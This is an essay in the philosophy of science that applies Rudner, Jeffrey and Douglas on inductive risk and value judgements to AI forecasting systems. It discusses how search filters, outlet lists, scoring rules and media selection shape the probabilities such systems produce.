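Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued against the ideal of value-free science on the grounds that accepting a hypothesis is part of scientific method and requires a value judgement. He thought the usual arguments against the ideal were weak. For example, values influence which problems scientists choose, but a defender can reply that this choice comes before the science begins.

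Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical matter. We want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever thought about the problem that way.

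Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all, but should report their probabilities and let each user decide what to do. The probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free from active virus might be high enough to inoculate a pet monkey but not a child. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once for everyone therefore gives either the vet or the physician the wrong answer. Even the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake.

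In the simplest case, someone can pay to prevent a loss, and paying is worthwhile when:

probability of the event > cost of protection / loss prevented

In the invented example of the dock strike, the full evidence supported a forecast of 19%. Two people can accept that forecast and still make different decisions. An importer who can spend $10,000 on another route to avoid losing $100,000 should do so at any probability above 10%, so the importer should change the route. A shopkeeper who can spend $3,000 on extra stock to avoid losing $10,000 should do so only above 30%, so the shopkeeper should wait.

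A forecasting system looks like Jeffrey's ideal scientist. It gives a probability and leaves the decision to the user, and the Brier score rewards an honest probability whatever the consequences of the event. Forecasting also avoids some of the difficulties that Jeffrey saw in his proposal. He admitted that it didn't resemble ordinary science, since physics books print Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability, but it does resemble forecasting. He also admitted that it required a satisfactory theory of how probable the evidence makes a hypothesis. Forecasters don't have one either, but they can check whether events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

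### Does a probability avoid the problem?

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that determining that a hypothesis has probability p means accepting another hypothesis, that its probability is p. If accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, so does reporting a probability. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's argument among the most serious objections to his view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

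Jeffrey's answer seems right for the final number. A model can forecast 19% without treating that number as exactly correct. For example, it might assign equal probability to 10% and 28% being the right answer, then average them to get 19%. The forecast already accounts for this uncertainty, so nobody has to decide that it is small enough to ignore.

This works only for doubts that reach the model. If a filter drops an article that might have mattered, the model can't take it into account. Jeffrey noted a related problem in a footnote. In the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory, a formula gives the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence, but Carnap called the choice of formula a practical decision.

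The philosopher Carl Hempel used "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argues that researchers also run this risk whenever they choose a method, classify data or interpret results. She agrees with Hempel that values have no role in whether a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis, given the background assumptions, but argues that they do help determine what evidence is available.

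Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years. Regulators relied on its counts of liver tumours in female rats. Pathologists evaluated the same liver slides in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry, and their counts differed each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify the slides, so they voted. Calling every borderline case harmless risks underestimating the danger to the public, while calling every one cancerous risks imposing needless costs on industry. Researchers couldn't easily avoid the choice by running a larger study, since even one with 200 rats cost about $3 million.

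A regulator who receives a probability based on those slides can decide how much risk to tolerate, but can't correct for undisclosed classifications. Douglas makes this point against Jeffrey's division of labour, arguing that scientists take risks at earlier stages that are "never brought to the light of public decision-making".

Douglas doesn't think values can replace evidence, so wanting a claim to be true is still no reason to believe it. Her argument also doesn't apply where there is almost no doubt, or where a mistake would affect nothing outside the field. And it requires the researcher to be able to foresee the consequences, which is hard for someone building a general forecasting tool without knowing who will use it.

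### Cut-offs, limits and lists

Much of the search process involves the kind of trade-off that the pathologists faced.

| Setting | If it is too strict | If it is too loose |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance cut-off | The model misses useful articles that don't closely match the question | The model reads about the wrong events |
| Limit on results | The model misses whatever ranks just below the limit | The search costs more and returns more repetition |
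| List of permitted outlets | The model misses stories that only a small local paper has | The model reads hoaxes and invented reports |

Each setting turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no decision about whether the model sees an article. The model usually gets no information about how many articles a filter dropped or how close they came to passing. So the system accepts some evidence and rejects the rest before it produces a probability, even though giving a probability was supposed to make acceptance unnecessary.

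Choosing these settings is part of answering the forecasting question. The system already has its question when it starts to search, and in the example of the parliamentary bill, different selections of evidence gave forecasts from 3% to 51% on the same question. A defender of the value-free ideal could compare these settings to the choice of a research problem, but that choice is made before the science begins.

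An ideal reasoner with unlimited time wouldn't need any of these settings. It could read everything, give a hoax site's report a likelihood ratio near 1, and leave the decision to the user, as Jeffrey wanted. Real systems need limits because reading costs money and irrelevant text can make their forecasts worse. These practical constraints create the trade-off, but someone still has to decide how to make it.

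A developer could show users some of the uncertainty by running the system with several settings. If three lists of outlets lead to forecasts of 12%, 19% and 34%, the user can see how much the forecast depends on the list. *Position* (2026), a paper on the datasets that scientists build for machine learning, recommends something similar. It argues that data pipelines have too many interacting settings for people to find a single clearly best version by hand. It proposes using machine learning to choose or combine acceptable pipelines and including the remaining uncertainty in the final claim. For a forecast, someone would still have to decide which lists were acceptable, and the system would still miss any report that all of them excluded.

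The paper is about method rather than ethics. Two settings can be equally defensible without differing morally, and a developer could then choose between them by tossing a coin. Douglas's argument applies only if the settings also lead to different mistakes and some mistakes matter more than others.

### Why not choose the most accurate settings?

A defender of neutrality can accept that the settings involve trade-offs but deny that they require value judgements. The developer can try different cut-offs, limits and lists on many questions and keep the combination that does best under a proper scoring rule (one that rewards honest forecasts), such as the Brier score. Small local papers go on the list if they improve the score, and hoax sites come off if they make it worse. Nobody has to consider who would be harmed by a mistake. The developer can also eventually check the forecasts against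 what happened, whereas the pathologists had no agreed answer for the borderline slides.

This is a strong argument, and it probably settles many choices. A filter that removes more hoaxes without losing any genuine reports is better for everyone. But suppose two systems differ only in which outlets they search, and the test has equal numbers of questions on two subjects.

| System | Domestic politics | Foreign conflicts | Average Brier score |
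|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

A and B have the same average accuracy, just as search providers can have the same average score while missing different evidence. A campaign manager would prefer A, while an aid agency would prefer B. A developer who can offer only one of them can't choose by average score and has to decide which mistakes matter more.

If w is the weight on foreign conflicts, the weighted scores are:

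A's score = 0.10 + 0.10 × w

B's score = 0.20 − 0.10 × w

The two systems' scores are equal only when w is one-half. In a test with twice as many questions on domestic politics, A would win by 0.133 to 0.167, although neither system had changed. Even an ordinary average therefore depends on a judgement about which questions to include. Most of Prophet Arena's events are sports, so an ordinary average over them gives sports more weight than everything else combined, though few people would say sports matter that much.

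The developer could avoid the choice by using A for domestic politics and B for foreign conflicts, which would give a score of 0.10 on both. This is clearly the right answer if the developer can afford to combine the systems. But a developer with a small budget may have to choose between more local papers and more translations of foreign ones.

Two systems with equal scores can also make different mistakes within one subject. Suppose the full evidence supports 25% on one question and 60% on another. System C forecasts 10% and 60%, while system D forecasts 25% and 45%. Each is 15 percentage points off on one question, so their expected Brier scores are the same. But D is better for someone who should act on any probability above 20%, because C's 10% would lead them to ignore the first event, while C is better for someone who should act only above 50%, because D's 45% would lead them to ignore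 the second.

The Brier score treats C and D as equal because it gives every such threshold the same weight. Let t be the probability above which a person acts, measured as the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. If the loss is 1, acting when nothing happens wastes t, and failing to act when the event happens costs an avoidable 1 − t. Then:

Brier score = 2 × average avoidable loss over all values of t from 0 to 1

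For example, if the forecast is f and the event doesn't happen, everyone whose threshold t is below f has wasted t. The average loss over all thresholds is f²/2, and doubling it gives f², the usual Brier score.

Few groups of users have thresholds spread so evenly. The logarithmic score gives extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. Suppose one system forecasts 1% when the evidence supports 10%, and another forecasts 40% when the evidence supports 50%. The first error is slightly smaller by the Brier score (0.008 against 0.010) but about seven times as large by the logarithmic score. Both rules are proper, meaning that they reward honest forecasts, so a developer needs some other reason to choose between them, such as how much harm a confident mistake would do.

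### Can the user choose the weights?

A developer doesn't need to decide which subject matters more if it publishes separate scores for each subject and lets users apply their own weights. This extends Jeffrey's division of labour from the forecast to the choice of system. An aid agency that puts 90% of the weight on foreign conflicts would get a weighted score of 0.19 for A and 0.11 for B, and choose B.

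Published scores would improve on a single average. They also come close to what Rudner wanted, since he thought objectivity lay at least partly in being precise about which value judgements an inquiry involves. A developer who states the weights openly follows his advice but is still making value judgements.

Users can only weight the categories that the developer reports, though. B's score of 0.10 on foreign conflicts could be an average of 0.05 on wars that English-language papers cover closely and 0.15 on the others. Someone who cares about a neglected war would need the separate figures, but with few questions in each category, those figures would be unreliable. And weights only help users choose among existing systems. If neither A nor B searches the radio stations that first report an attack, changing the weights won't make either system find those reports.

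Public forecasts raise a further difficulty because people use them for different purposes. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions. A company that commissions its own system can set the cut-offs to suit itself. A published forecast of a civil war might serve ministries, aid agencies and the people living there, but it comes from one search with one set of cut-offs. Jeffrey's own argument applies here. If no single decision about the vaccine suits both the physician and the vet, there may be no single cut-off that suits all these readers, and a cut-off, unlike a probability, is already a yes-or-no decision.

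Philosophers still disagree about how widely the argument from inductive risk applies. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) reply to Brian MacGillivray, who rejects the argument for risk assessment and defends the value-free ideal. They grant that his criticisms work against some versions of the argument, but maintain that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method or general rule can resolve. The choice between A and B supports this narrower claim, because a proper scoring rule is a formal method and ranks the two equally.

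### What search engines and newspapers have already left out

Search engines and newspapers select much of what a model reads before a forecasting system applies its own filters, so the system's developers don't fully control the selection. Researchers criticized search engines and newspapers long before language models used them.

In *Shaping the web* (2000), Introna and Nissenbaum argue that search engines systematically exclude some sites and types of site, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident, and make others prominent. They consider this a political problem because it narrows what the Web can offer, and doubt that competition would fix it. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Searching Web Equality*, they feared that "popular, wealthy, and powerful sites" would overwhelm other voices, and wanted search engines to disclose their ranking rules in full. A forecasting developer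 who buys search results from a commercial provider usually can't disclose the provider's ranking rules, because the provider keeps them private.

*Does Google shape what we know?* presents a different view, that search engines only channel attention and their users collectively determine the outcome. That defence is weaker for a forecasting agent, because the people whose behaviour influences a ranking were mostly not trying to forecast anything, and their interests may differ from those of the person who needs the forecast.

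Introna and Nissenbaum are also concerned with more than accuracy. A system that reads only large news agencies might forecast a conflict very well without ever using a report by the people who live there. Someone could object to that even if the missing reports wouldn't have changed any forecast. Competition between forecasting systems might improve accuracy, since users can compare scores, but it wouldn't correct this exclusion.

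Newspapers select even earlier, using only about 15% of the material available on a given day, according to McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). McCombs and Shaw tested whether the media influence which issues people consider important, rather than which side they take. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who hadn't firmly decided how to vote. They asked what the key issues were, regardless of what the politicians were saying, and compared the answers with the coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts.

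The correlation between the coverage and the voters' answers was 0.967 for major news items and 0.979 for minor ones. These figures are imprecise if they rest on the five issues that the paper lists, such as foreign policy and civil rights, because the 95% interval for major items would then run from about 0.58 to nearly 1. Among voters who leaned toward a candidate, the answers matched the news as a whole better than the news about that candidate's party in 18 of 24 comparisons, so these voters weren't just repeating their own side's message.

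McCombs and Shaw acknowledge that the correlations don't prove that the media set the agenda. Newspapers may follow their readers' concerns, or both may respond to events such as the war in Vietnam. They think it less likely that newspapers followed readers, because none of the nine outlets was based in Chapel Hill. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* describes continuing disagreement in later research about the direction of causation. A researcher can avoid this problem with a forecasting system by changing the articles and running the same question again.

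### Unavoidable, biased or a matter of values?

A newspaper leaves out most of its material, which shows that selection is unavoidable but not that it is biased. A system that draws ten articles at random from an archive also leaves out nearly everything, yet over many questions its articles won't lean further toward Yes or No than the archive does.

Selection biases a forecast if it systematically moves the forecast away from what the full evidence supports. Whether this happens is an empirical question, which researchers can investigate by adding the missing evidence. Introna and Nissenbaum use "bias" to mean unequal prominence among websites, which may or may not bias a forecast in this sense. A forecast can also be biased without a value judgement, for example by a programming error that drops every article containing the word "not".

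Choosing what the model reads is a value judgement when the choice depends on whose mistakes matter more or who deserves to be heard. Such a choice can be made without biasing any forecast. A health agency might devote most of its searches to disease outbreaks because it considers them the most important events to predict. Its forecasts on other subjects would use less evidence and so be less accurate, but they needn't lean toward Yes or No.

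Many settings don't express anyone's values in this sense, because nobody thought about them. A developer who keeps a search tool's default of ten results may have no view about whether foreign wars matter more than domestic elections, but the default can still make forecasts of one better than forecasts of the other. Rudner thought that scientific work requires value judgements, and he worried more about the ones scientists make "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly", because nobody examines those.
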